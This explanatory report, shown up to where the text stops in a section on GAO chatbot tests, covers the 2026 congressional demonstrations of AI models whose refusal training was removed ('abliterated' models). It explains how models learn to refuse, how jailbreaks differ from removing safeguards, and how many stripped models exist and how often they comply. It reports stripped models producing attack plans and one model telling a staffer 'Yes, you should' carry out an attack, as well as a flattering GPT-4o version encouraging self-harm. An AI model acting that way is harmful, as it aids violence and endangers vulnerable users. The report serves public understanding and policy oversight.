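# The 2026 congressional briefing on AI models with their safeguards removed

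## What are AI safeguards, and what does it mean to remove them?

On 22 April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives asked AI models questions about attacks, using models whose safeguards had been removed. The House Homeland Security Committee held the closed-door session with the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research center at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security. NCITE (2026) reported that the models answered in detail, without the refusals users get from mainstream products.

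Safeguards are all the measures that keep an AI model from giving harmful help. They include the model's own training and the filters, monitoring and account rules that a company puts around it. News reports usually call them "guardrails". Whether a safeguard is inside the model or outside it largely determines if it remains in place once the company no longer controls the model.

### How a model learns to refuse

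The models at the briefing were large language models, programs that learn patterns from an enormous amount of text and use them to produce text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build such models in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples from across the internet. The model makes predictions about this material, and when a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

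A model learns from its training text rather than from facts that developers write in by hand. Developers filter the text beforehand, but the collections are so large that filtering is expensive and error-prone, and much dangerous knowledge is also ordinary knowledge. Learning from virology papers makes a model more useful to a virologist, and for the same reason may make it more useful to someone planning harm with a virus.

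Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly in the second stage of training, called post-training. People write examples of good answers and rate the model's answers, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes "legions of workers" who teach models when and how to turn a request down. Developers also write requests designed to get past the refusals and train the model on those requests.

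OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. The company still wants ChatGPT to discuss violence with a student or a historian, but without operational detail. That line is hard to draw. NPR notes that models answer some harmful requests, while users complain that they refuse innocent ones.

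Post-training of this kind changes how the model responds to a request but does not remove the underlying knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pre-training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change afterwards. Some researchers have tried to do so with "unlearning", extra training meant to suppress a particular body of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Bengio and colleagues judge that current versions are often fragile and can damage other abilities. A model that declines to explain something may therefore still be able to explain it, though its explanation would not necessarily be good.

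### The layers around a closed model

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models, which people can reach only through the provider's service. This lets the provider monitor, change or withdraw them. Each chatbot is a model with a good deal of other software attached, and refusal training is only the innermost safeguard.

OpenAI described its outer safeguards six days after the briefing. Automated systems scan what users write and do for signs of a violation. Trained reviewers then read flagged conversations and accounts in context, because software can detect an alarming phrase but miss the intent behind it. If the reviewers find a serious violation, the company aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to prevent them from opening new ones. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies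 the police.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that works on usage policies, model training, tests for harmful output and real-time enforcement. The company routinely suspends accounts. It counted about 52,000 appeals against account bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans on appeal. Those figures cover bans of every kind, so they do not show how many users had asked about violence.

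The layers also affect one another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Another safeguard collects warning signs across separate conversations. Whether a closed model answers a request can therefore depend on what the provider already knows about the account.

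Providers use several safeguards together because each one sometimes fails. OpenAI tests how well the model alone resists attempts to get around its refusals, and treats the result as a measure of one safeguard. The product also has classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds), which make harmful help much harder to obtain. Even so, Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that attempts to bypass safeguards were succeeding less often than before but still at a relatively high rate.

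There is some direct evidence that imperfect safeguards are worth having. In *AI-Driven Malevolent Creativity* (2025), Samuel Hunter and Joel Elson, who also led the April session for NCITE, studied how AI tools with and without constraints affected the harmful ideas people came up with in response to a social threat. The constrained tool suppressed such ideas. Hunter and Elson infer that safeguards can prevent attacks from being planned. This goes further than their result, which concerns only ideas, and most harmful ideas never become plans.

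### What disappears with a download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights as a file. Anyone can download, run and alter the file, and the developer cannot recall it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released models this way. People often call these models "open source", although most developers don't release the training data and code that the term normally implies.

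Such models are useful because a hospital or law firm can keep sensitive records on its own machines, researchers can examine the models directly, and a small team can adapt them to a language that the large companies serve badly. But most of the safeguards described above are part of the provider's service, so they do not come with the file.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model on a private computer |
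|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Inside the model, under the provider's control | Still inside the model at download, but the user can alter the model |
| Filters on questions and answers | The provider runs them | Absent, or present only if the user keeps them |
| Account monitoring and human review | The provider can see use and investigate | Gone |
| Suspension and referral to police | The provider can act on what it sees | Gone, since there is no account |
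| Correction or withdrawal of the model | The provider can do it for all users | Existing copies stay in use |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row by comparing two OpenAI releases. After an update to the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published later that year, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. A website that hosts a model can deter casual users by taking its copy down, but it can't remove the copies people already have.

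In September, NCITE (2026) called the use of downloaded models "untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement". The developer cannot see this use, because the model needs no internet connection and no company receives the conversation. This also means that no provider can notice a worrying exchange while it is happening. But NCITE's claim is too strong if taken literally, because a computer that investigators seize may still contain saved conversations.

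The loss also depends on where the model runs. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can add its own filters and account monitoring. Developers commonly give open-weight models refusal training too, and a newly downloaded copy of such a model will still refuse many harmful requests. Someone has to alter that copy to produce the kind of model the lawmakers saw.

### Two meanings of "jailbroken"

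Nearly every account of the briefing calls the models "jailbroken", though specialists normally use the word differently. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts, meaning requests worded to get past a model's refusal training, and Bengio and colleagues define the term similarly. A jailbreak in this sense leaves the model and its safeguards unchanged, so the next person who asks plainly gets the same refusals. If the model is closed, the provider may detect the attempt, ban the account and train later versions to resist it.

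The change to the models at the briefing was lasting. Their tendency to refuse is weak or absent in every conversation, so users need no special wording. Anyone who receives a copy of the file gets the altered model, and no provider can notice or repair the change.

Press coverage conflates removing a model's safeguards with bypassing them. The Politico article in the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) begins with "jailbroken" models that have lost their built-in protections. It then turns to hackers who get around the safeguards of popular chatbots, and to a hacking campaign that misused Claude, without distinguishing these cases from the first. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) describes jailbroken models as "manipulated to bypass" their guardrails, which could mean either removal or bypassing.

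NCITE adds to the confusion by calling the altered models "jailbroken" versions of typical chatbots, which could easily lead a reader to think someone had switched off ChatGPT's safeguards. But to alter ChatGPT in a way OpenAI could neither see nor reverse, someone would need a copy of its weights, which OpenAI does not publish. Thieves could in principle steal them, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. People usually make these altered models from open-weight models, which anyone may lawfully download.

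A rule requiring OpenAI or Anthropic to make their chatbots more resistant to cleverly worded prompts would do nothing about an altered model file on a private laptop.

### Censored, uncensored and abliterated

NCITE sorts models under its own three labels. "Censored" models have safety mechanisms that restrict harmful output and refuse malicious requests; NCITE puts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in this group. "Uncensored" models are less likely to refuse. "Abliterated" models, whose name blends "ablation" and "obliteration", have had their refusal mechanism disabled, and NCITE describes them as answering freely and in detail. The general term for the last two is "stripped model", which means an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it seldom or never refuses.

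An abliterated model is useful only if it can still do what the original could. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a model can lose its tendency to refuse requests while largely keeping its other abilities.

"Censored" is a loaded word for a model that refuses to help plan a bombing, and the label covers models with different protections. Claude has refusal training and a company monitoring its use, while an unaltered open-weight model on a home computer has only the refusal training. Both would count as censored by NCITE's description, but only the open-weight model could have its safeguards removed in a few steps.

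"Uncensored" also means different things in different documents. NCITE's September article uses it for the middle group and treats abliterated models as a separate, more extreme kind. In April, NCITE used the word for the demonstration's models in general, and the House Homeland Security Committee wrote of extremists turning to "uncensored" or "unrestricted" models without distinguishing models that refuse less from those that can no longer refuse. A statement about "uncensored AI" from either body may therefore refer to the middle group or to every stripped model.

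## What happened at the April briefing and its repeat in September?

On the afternoon of Wednesday 22 April, a team from NCITE brought laptops to a meeting room on Capitol Hill and let members of the House question AI models with their safeguards removed. The session was closed, and only a few accounts of it are public. Dana Nickel of Politico spoke to members afterwards and drew on research that NCITE gave reporters during the briefing. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) reprints Nickel's article below the committee's own introduction. NCITE published its account, with photographs, on 24 April, the same day as the committee. The committee and NCITE had organised the event, so both had a strong interest in presenting it as a success.

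### The center and its team

NCITE is one of the Department of Homeland Security's Centers of Excellence, which are university research centers that the department funds. It received that status and a ten-year cooperative agreement in 2020, and its grant comes from the department's Science and Technology Directorate. According to a disclaimer on NCITE's website, its authors' views and conclusions should not be taken as the department's official policies.

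Several accounts of the briefing don't clearly separate NCITE from the Department of Homeland Security. The committee's April release introduced the presenters as "the Department of Homeland Security's" center. In Nickel's Politico article, as the committee reprinted it, "Department of Homeland Security researchers" gave the demonstration and "DHS officials" explained how censored and abliterated models differ. NCITE's own account names ten people on the team, all of them its researchers or students, and no department official. A later release from the House Homeland Security Committee named NCITE without attaching the department's name. A department official may also have spoken, but nobody has named one. Someone who read only the Politico article could easily conclude that the federal government had assessed these models and was reporting its findings to Congress, when university staff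 and students gave the demonstration.

Sam Hunter and Joel Elson led the session. Hunter is NCITE's senior scientist and director of academic research, and studies "malevolent creativity", or how people come up with ideas that are both new and harmful. Elson is an assistant professor of informatics, and NCITE lists his specialities as collaboration technologies and decision support systems. The rest of the team were researcher Ares Boira Lopez and seven students.

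Some of them had worked on the subject for a while. Two of the students, Emma Theobald and Alexis D'Amato, are named first on a report on malign uses of AI that NCITE (2025) discussed on its podcast. The cases range from specialised language models without constraints to AI-generated music and autonomous weapons. In *Malevolent Creativity*, Hunter and Elson (2025) planned two further experiments on how autonomous AI systems and robots affect the harmful ideas people produce. They would vary how strongly participants felt they belonged to a group, and whether the harm seemed to them like defense or attack.

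The two leaders' expertise is in how people arrive at harmful ideas and how software helps them do so. Neither lists explosives or weapons as a field. This doesn't count against the demonstration, since it set out to show that the models answer, but the presenters' presence didn't guarantee that the answers were correct.

### What members typed and what they said afterwards

NCITE's photographs show students standing beside laptops while members tried the models or watched. In one, Gabe Evans of Colorado types with the student Meg Shercliffe next to him. In others, Sheri Biggs of South Carolina works at a laptop with Erin Johnson, and Matt Van Epps of Tennessee looks with James Heldridge at a screen on a podium. NCITE reported that both students and members entered requests involving attacks, explosives and "other violent activity".

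The presenters did not name the models, which came from American and foreign developers. Nickel's opening sentence mentions cyberattacks along with bombs and terror plots. But members told reporters that the briefing dealt largely with information for acts of terror, such as bombing the Capitol or committing a mass shooting, and none of the members quoted described a cyberattack.

Only one member's own question is on record. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, told reporters that he had asked about kidnapping a fellow member. He said the model "spit out an answer in under three seconds" that covered ways to find members, where to look for them and "the best spots to do it". NCITE repeated the quotation about speed in its own account, but language models produce text in seconds on almost any subject, so the speed does not show how good the plan was.

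The story had changed a little by the summer. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed an interview Garbarino gave to Punchbowl News, a newsletter about Congress. Punchbowl paraphrased him as saying "one unspecified model" had shown a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker in 30 seconds. Garbarino was probably recalling his own question from April. The two times are compatible if an answer began within three seconds and took 30 to finish, but he may also have misremembered or been talking about another demonstration.

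Raw Story presented the kidnapping plan as part of Anthropic's demonstration of Claude Mythos, then its newest model. The sentence it quotes from Punchbowl does not include that claim. The House Homeland Security Committee had by then received a briefing on Mythos, according to its *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Frontier AI* (2026), so the two subjects would be easy to confuse in an interview that touched on both. Mythos is a closed model, so a kidnapping plan from it would mean that Anthropic's safeguards had failed, and the June article is not evidence of that.

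Evans gave the most alarming example. He told Politico that the session showed what happens when someone takes the guardrails off and asks, "How do I make a nuclear bomb?" Models without safeguards, he added, "gave answers to all of those things." The published quotation includes only that one question, so it is unclear what else "all of those things" covered. Evans did not say whether he, a colleague or a student typed the question, or whether the answer was an encyclopedia-style outline, a working design or something in between.

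August Pfluger of Texas called the demonstration "really scary". He said AI is supposed to have guardrails on questions like "How would you terrorize a school?" and "What type of weapons would you use?" The remark, as printed, suggests that he had watched a model answer such questions, though he did not say so.

Andy Ogles of Tennessee, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, was more struck by how easily anyone could get the models. He said most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access", which "increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this." In a video that the committee's Republicans released, he said such software was available "on kind of the black market right now" and that people could use it to "build weapons of mass destruction". NPR, which reported the video, pointed out that the websites where people download these models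 are not black markets, so Ogles's first description was the accurate one. This matters in practice because police can try to shut down an illegal market, whereas these models are on public websites that programmers use every day.

### NCITE's own comparison

The best-known example from the briefing came from research that NCITE gave to reporters, not from a member of Congress. The research compared two models, one censored and one abliterated. Users had asked both for a plan to attack the America 250 celebration, the events in Washington that summer for the country's 250th anniversary, and to "harm as many attendees as possible."

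The censored model declined, replying that it could not "provide information or guidance on illegal or harmful activities." The abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions.

Because both models received the same request, the comparison is more informative than a member's recollection of a single answer. It clearly shows an audience new to the subject the main thing they needed to see, that one model refuses a request that another fulfils. But Politico's description leaves out most of what a reader would need to learn more from the comparison, including the names of the models. Nickel gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of censored models, so a reader might suppose that one of them refused, but the article does not confirm this.

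It is also unclear whether the two models were versions of the same one. If they were, their different replies would be good evidence of what removing the refusal mechanism does, but if they came from different developers, other differences between them could explain some of the contrast. A stricter test would put many requests, several times each, to one open-weight model before and after someone altered it. The comparison also shows only that the second model complied. Nothing NCITE gave reporters, so far as Politico described it, addressed whether that model's instructions would have worked.

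### Who was in the room

The accounts differ on the audience. Nickel wrote that the briefing was "for all House lawmakers". In September NCITE wrote that Hunter and Elson had brought a group in April to show the models to "the 33-member homeland security committee". NCITE also wrote that lawmakers were so shocked and impressed that they asked for a repeat for all of Congress. The committee mentioned "members and staff" without saying whose.

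Both versions could be true if the committee invited everyone and mainly its own members came, though NCITE's version better explains why a second, wider event seemed necessary. Nobody has published attendance figures, so it would be a mistake to say that "the House" saw the demonstration.

The committee has described the session as bipartisan at least three times, in its April release, in the May announcement of Ogles's hearing and in a later release. The subheading of the April release, however, reads "House Republicans see inside the adversary's playbook". The accounts from Politico, the committee and NCITE name six members between them: Garbarino, Ogles, Evans, Pfluger, Biggs and Van Epps. NCITE's report on the September event names Garbarino again and four others. All ten members named across the two demonstrations are Republicans.

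None of these accounts quotes a Democrat on either demonstration or reports that one attended. The only sign that any took part is the committee's word "bipartisan", which could mean only that both parties received invitations. Democrats may well have been there, though. Some may have left without speaking to reporters, and a Republican chairman's press office has little reason to feature them.

Elson described the April event as "government, academia, and industry coming together". The published accounts don't fully support this description either, as they name no company that took part.

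### The September demonstration

NCITE returned on 1 September for a larger event, an all-day exhibition the committee had organised in its hearing room in the Cannon House Office Building, called "25 Years Later: A Demonstration of Innovation in the Aftermath of 9/11". NCITE was the only academic partner. It sent six researchers and eight students, some of whom had spent the summer preparing. Visitors included members, their staff and other federal employees. The description that follows relies on an article NCITE's communications office published two days later.

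The April session was a single briefing, but in September visitors could go round seven laptop stations, where they learned how the models can radicalise users, acquire resources, propose targets, create propaganda and predict the outcome of an attack. Austin Doctor, NCITE's director of strategic initiatives, and Clint Plozay, a recent computer science graduate, added a display on drones. They showed mapping software that NCITE had built to track cartel drones at the border, and told visitors that abliterated models could help terrorists build and use drones.

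Garbarino came back and entered a request under Theobald's direction, while Adrian Smith of Nebraska and Vince Fong of California watched. NCITE did not report what he asked this time. Eli Crane of Arizona, a member of the committee, spoke with one of the students. Don Bacon, whose Omaha district includes NCITE's headquarters, had not known about abliterated models before. He visited the stations and discussed with the researchers how to defend against such systems.

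Bacon seems to have been typical. Hunter said that some representatives had never seen models of this kind and that they were usually surprised "that they exist and they're so easy to obtain". Garbarino, who had done the most to get colleagues in front of the laptops, said in the June interview relayed by Raw Story that about 95 percent of his colleagues "don't understand what the hell's going on" with AI. The number was more a figure of speech than an estimate.

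According to NCITE, one of three congressional staffers at Boira Lopez's laptop asked a model how to carry out a terrorist attack. When it replied with a step-by-step plan, the staffer typed, "Should I do this?"

"Yes, you should," the model answered.

The staffers shook their heads. "It'll tell you what to do … and then tell you to do it," said one, who works for a member from Louisiana.

Hunter had already described this kind of encouragement to NPR in May, and considered it more worrying than the information itself. He said some abliterated models have a "bubbly persona" that responds to a bomb plot with "Oh, what a great idea". He asked listeners to imagine a person with no other social connection, whom such a model might lead "down a darker path". The fear is reasonable, because someone who could find every fact in a library might still be held back by doubt, and constant encouragement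 could weaken that doubt.

A single "yes" is weak evidence for it, though. Chatbots, including closed models with their safeguards in place, tend to agree with their users, as OpenAI's trouble with a flattering version of GPT-4o showed. The staffer's question also followed a conversation that had treated the attack as a project to be carried out, and a language model bases each reply on the text before it. A differently worded question, or the same one on another try, might have produced a "no" from the same model. Somebody would have to run many such conversations and count the results to find out how often stripped models urge people towards violence, and whether they do it more than the original models. Neither of NCITE's accounts of its demonstrations includes such a count.

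Pedro Allende, the department's Under Secretary for Science and Technology, defended the format. "Seeing is believing," he said, and argued that a briefing paper could not replace the chance for a member of Congress to "physically type on a keyboard" and see the result. Allende was hardly a neutral visitor, as his directorate funds NCITE. He is probably right that the method persuades people. But a member who types a question learns only that the model will answer it. A confident, well-organised plan full of errors looks much the same on the screen as a sound one, and most members of Congress cannot tell them apart.

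NCITE's director, Gina Ligon, said the purpose of the visit was to show the center's findings to the people who are "going to make the laws" that police then enforce.

### What nobody has published

Neither NCITE nor the committee has released a transcript of either demonstration, a list of the requests, or the names of the models. They also have not published any expert review of the models' answers.

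There are good reasons to withhold some of this. A transcript that included the answers would be a collection of attack plans, and a list of the models would have told reporters and lawmakers which ones to look for. But without the names, it is harder to judge what the briefing showed, because models differ greatly in ability. A small model that fits on an ordinary laptop may produce a vague or mistaken plan where a large one does better, and it is not public whether the models ran on the laptops in the room or on bigger machines elsewhere. It is also unclear which kind of stripped model a given member was using in April, since NPR called the models "abliterated" and NCITE used its looser label.

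The one comparison the committee seemed keen to draw was between American and foreign models. Garbarino had opened an investigation that month, with the chairman of the House's China committee, into the growing use of Chinese AI in the United States. Members tried both American and foreign models, but without the models' names or the results, outsiders can't tell whether any of the foreign ones were Chinese or whether they behaved differently from the American ones.

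The committee wrote in its release that NCITE's "latest findings" show extremists "increasingly turning to" models without safeguards, and repeated the sentence in May. A demonstration could not establish such a trend, and neither release gives a number or a case. In its own account of the April session, NCITE made the more modest claim that the tools are becoming more accessible and the risks are growing with them.

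NCITE could publish much more without helping an attacker. It could report how many requests it gave each model and how many each one answered, and it could have specialists grade the answers and release only the grades. So far, the only published judgments of what the models produced come from the team that brought the laptops and from members and staff who saw the output for a few minutes.

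## How common and how capable are models with their safeguards removed?

Andy Ogles was right that models with their safeguards removed are easy to get. Anyone can download thousands of them for free from public websites, mainly Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million AI models of all kinds.

Someone who downloads a model with its safeguards removed does not need to know how to remove them, because another person has already done it. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that making such a model used to be a senior specialist's job and that a $400 laptop is now enough. A $400 laptop could handle only a small model, however, and Schwartz's company sells safety testing, so it benefits from concern about this.

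### How many there are

NCITE wrote in September 2026 that no abliterated models existed in 2023 and that more than 5,000 existed by the time of writing. Three months earlier, NPR reported over 6,000 on Hugging Face alone, up from about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj (2025) made the broadest count in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searching Hugging Face for labels commonly attached to models with weakened safeguards and finding 8,608 repositories (the folders where the site stores models).

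| Source | Date | What the source counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCITE | 2023 | Abliterated models | None |
| NPR | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | Repositories on Hugging Face with any of about 20 labels | 8,608 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |

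The counts measure different things, so the apparent fall after 2025 may not be real. NCITE and NPR counted only abliterated models, while Sokhansanj included models whose safeguards had been removed by any method. Sokhansanj's labels also included "roleplay", which probably brought in some models made for interactive fiction. NCITE's "more than 5,000" is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict NPR's "over 6,000". Neither organisation explained how it counted.

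NCITE's count of zero for 2023 covers only abliterated models. People were already making stripped models in other ways, and Sokhansanj's monthly figures show the number of stripped models rising from the middle of that year. Some of the tenfold growth that NPR reported may therefore come from people switching to a newer method. Sokhansanj found that the number of new stripped models grew fastest in late 2024 and that growth had slowed by the summer of 2025.

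Several repositories can also hold the same model, because volunteers repackage popular models in different sizes for different computers and may give each package its own repository. One account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories, nearly a fifth. The 20 accounts with the most downloads, out of 1,303, held more than half of the repositories and supplied 86 percent of the downloads. Most of the accounts seem to belong to individuals or small groups.

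Downloads are an even worse measure of how many people use these models. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads in all, but Hugging Face does not publish how many people made them. Someone who sets up a new computer, or rents a new machine online each week, may download the same file many times. One small, unaltered model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the stripped models together. The total is also too low because the site gave no figure for 837 of the repositories and can't count copies that people pass to each other or get elsewhere.

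Nobody knows how many people use models with their safeguards removed, or how many of those users intend violence. Some use them for pornography or security research. But the counts show that the supply is large and that closing one or two accounts would not end it.

Sokhansanj's figures are also relevant to the comparison between American and foreign models that interested the House Homeland Security Committee. A ban on Chinese models would not have affected most of the repositories in the collection. About half held altered versions of Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. The share held by Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 17 percent before March 2025 to 32 percent afterwards. The share held by Google's Gemma models nearly tripled over the same period, to 12 percent.

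### How often they comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models came from the main model families and varied widely in size. On average, they complied with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the unaltered models with 19.2 percent. The title of NPR's report describes models that "will never say 'no'", which overstates the altered models' average compliance in this test.

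Some requests were for criminal instructions, such as a script for a phishing scam. Others were for election disinformation, ways to evade regulations, or stereotypes about a group of people. An AI model drafted the requests, and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. All but three had no wording meant to get past a refusal.

The averages probably understate how much alteration changes the answers to serious requests. Sokhansanj chose many of the requests to match European or Chinese regulations, and the unaltered models complied most often with requests in areas that Chinese law regulates, such as "social stability". A developer outside China may see no reason to train a model to refuse such requests. The unaltered models almost never complied with requests for harmful instructions, while the altered ones did so more than three-quarters of the time.

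The comparison has some weaknesses. The five unaltered models were not the originals of all 20 altered ones, so the two averages are not a before-and-after measurement. Partial answers counted as compliance. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, although in a sample of 300 it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7 percent of the time on whether a model had complied. The grades did not measure whether the answers were correct, and the requests were a broad sample of misconduct rather than a test of terrorist planning.

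The typical model with its safeguards removed still failed to give a usable answer to one request in five, usually because it refused, so "never" is too strong. The most compliant model in the test answered nearly everything, and a demonstrator trying to impress an audience would naturally choose one like it.

Some open-weight models refuse so few risky requests that they hardly need altering. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. The tasks covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. A count of models with their safeguards removed leaves out models like this one, because nobody has altered them.

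### What alteration does to a model's other abilities

Arditi and colleagues found that removing a model's refusals barely lowers its scores on tests of general knowledge but lowers them more on tests of truthfulness, which ask questions that have a popular but false answer. An altered model may therefore answer general-knowledge questions nearly as well as the original but be somewhat more likely to repeat a common misconception.

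Alteration can also change a model's judgment on matters unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked a Google model, an Alibaba model and an abliterated version of each to predict whether the share prices of 60 companies on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall in the coming week. All four models were given the same evidence and made each prediction five times, over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions.

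Stock predictions suited the experiment because their accuracy is close to chance and no model has a reason to refuse them. The two original models refused none of their 10,800 prediction requests. Any difference between an original and its altered version therefore had to be a side effect of removing the safeguards.

The altered models were more optimistic than the originals but no better at predicting. Google's predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often, and Alibaba's 7.4 points more often. The difference also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market alone does not explain it. Both altered models gave longer justifications and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when Fafuła's instructions made them criticise their own decisions. Stated confidence fell slightly for Google's model and rose for Alibaba's.

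This optimism may be related to the encouragement to violence that Samuel Hunter and the congressional staffers saw, but that is a guess, because the experiment used only one task, in Polish, and the same supplier made both altered models. Fafuła allows that the optimism could be part of a more general tendency to be positive or agreeable, which could also explain the encouragement.

Fewer expressions of doubt would put someone planning an attack at a disadvantage if the answers were no more accurate, because that person would have less warning of which parts were wrong.

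### How far they trail the best closed models

A stripped model can't be much more capable than the open-weight model it came from, so the most capable one anyone could make today depends on the best open-weight model developers have published.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

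These figures depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, but the gap will grow each day until a better open-weight model appears. An average over a longer period is steadier. In May, the research group Epoch AI found, using its own index, that the best open-weight models had trailed by about four months on average since January.

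The gap in cybersecurity has been somewhat wider. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored 160, while the leading closed models scored 171. Its score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in March and April, which put it six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart warned that some scores come from only a few tests, and they made the comparison before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

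Two government bodies have assessed the earlier GLM-5.2. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and another recent open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true because closed models improve a great deal in half a year.

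The six-month gap between closed and open-weight models protects against some dangers more than others. It can matter a lot when defenders are competing with attackers, because a company can use a newer closed model to find and fix its weaknesses first. It matters less when a model only has to reach a certain level of capability to be dangerous. If a closed model could give real help with some kind of attack in the spring, an open-weight model may be able to give the same help by the autumn, with no provider monitoring its use.

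Models that are months behind can also be very capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### What a home computer can run

These comparisons concern the best open-weight models, which most people could not run at home. A model runs well only if its weights fit in the computer's fast memory, ideally on the graphics card. Each weight normally takes two bytes, so a model with eight billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes.

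That is the most common size in Sokhansanj's collection, and it fits on a mid-range gaming card. Owners of weaker machines can use compressed versions, which store each weight less precisely and lose some accuracy. Some of these run on phones. A computer without a suitable graphics card can run a model from its ordinary memory, but more slowly. If NCITE's models ran on the laptops in the meeting room, they were probably small ones like these.

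A stripped model's size affects how good its answers are, but smaller models are not more likely to refuse. In Sokhansanj's test, some models with 14 billion weights complied at least as often as models with 70 billion.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offers the model for download and lists its size as 2.8 trillion weights. 问舟 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT Home, put the full file at about 5.6 terabytes and a heavily compressed version at 1.4 terabytes, and concluded that consumer graphics cards could not practically run the model. Even the compressed version would fill the memory of nearly 60 cards that have 24 gigabytes each.

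Running a model of that size requires a data center or machines rented in one. Renting is not difficult, but it usually involves an account and a payment, so the user gives up some of the privacy that makes local models attractive to criminals. A hosted service would save the user from setting up the machines, but few offered stripped models when Sokhansanj looked in October 2025. On one large marketplace, only one of the 529 models available to run online was uncensored.

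The 93-day gap therefore applies to what a well-equipped organisation could run. For an individual, the best evidence is Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. Epoch AI cautioned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to do well on particular tests. If the estimate still holds, a gaming computer will be able to run models that match today's best closed models on such tests sometime in 2027.

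## Do mainstream chatbots refuse the same requests?

In April, NCITE's censored model declined a request that was easy to refuse, because it named a public celebration and asked for a plan to hurt as many people there as possible. Mainstream chatbots usually refuse such requests. But in two investigations published in 2026, chatbots with their safeguards in place gave help with violence. Both investigations tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which NCITE put in its "censored" group.

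One investigation was an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, conducted the other with the broadcaster CNN.

### How GAO tested four chatbots

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to examine how people could use commercially available AI for malicious purposes. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is dated 16 October and was released on 18 November. Hassan plans to hold hearings on AI risks in the new year.

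Based on usage statistics, GAO identified Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini as the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026. After consulting experts, it chose two scenarios. In one, the user wanted to build a bomb that would cause mass casualties, and in the other, to attack the electrical grid and cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to each scenario and labeled the four A to D in its results instead of naming them.

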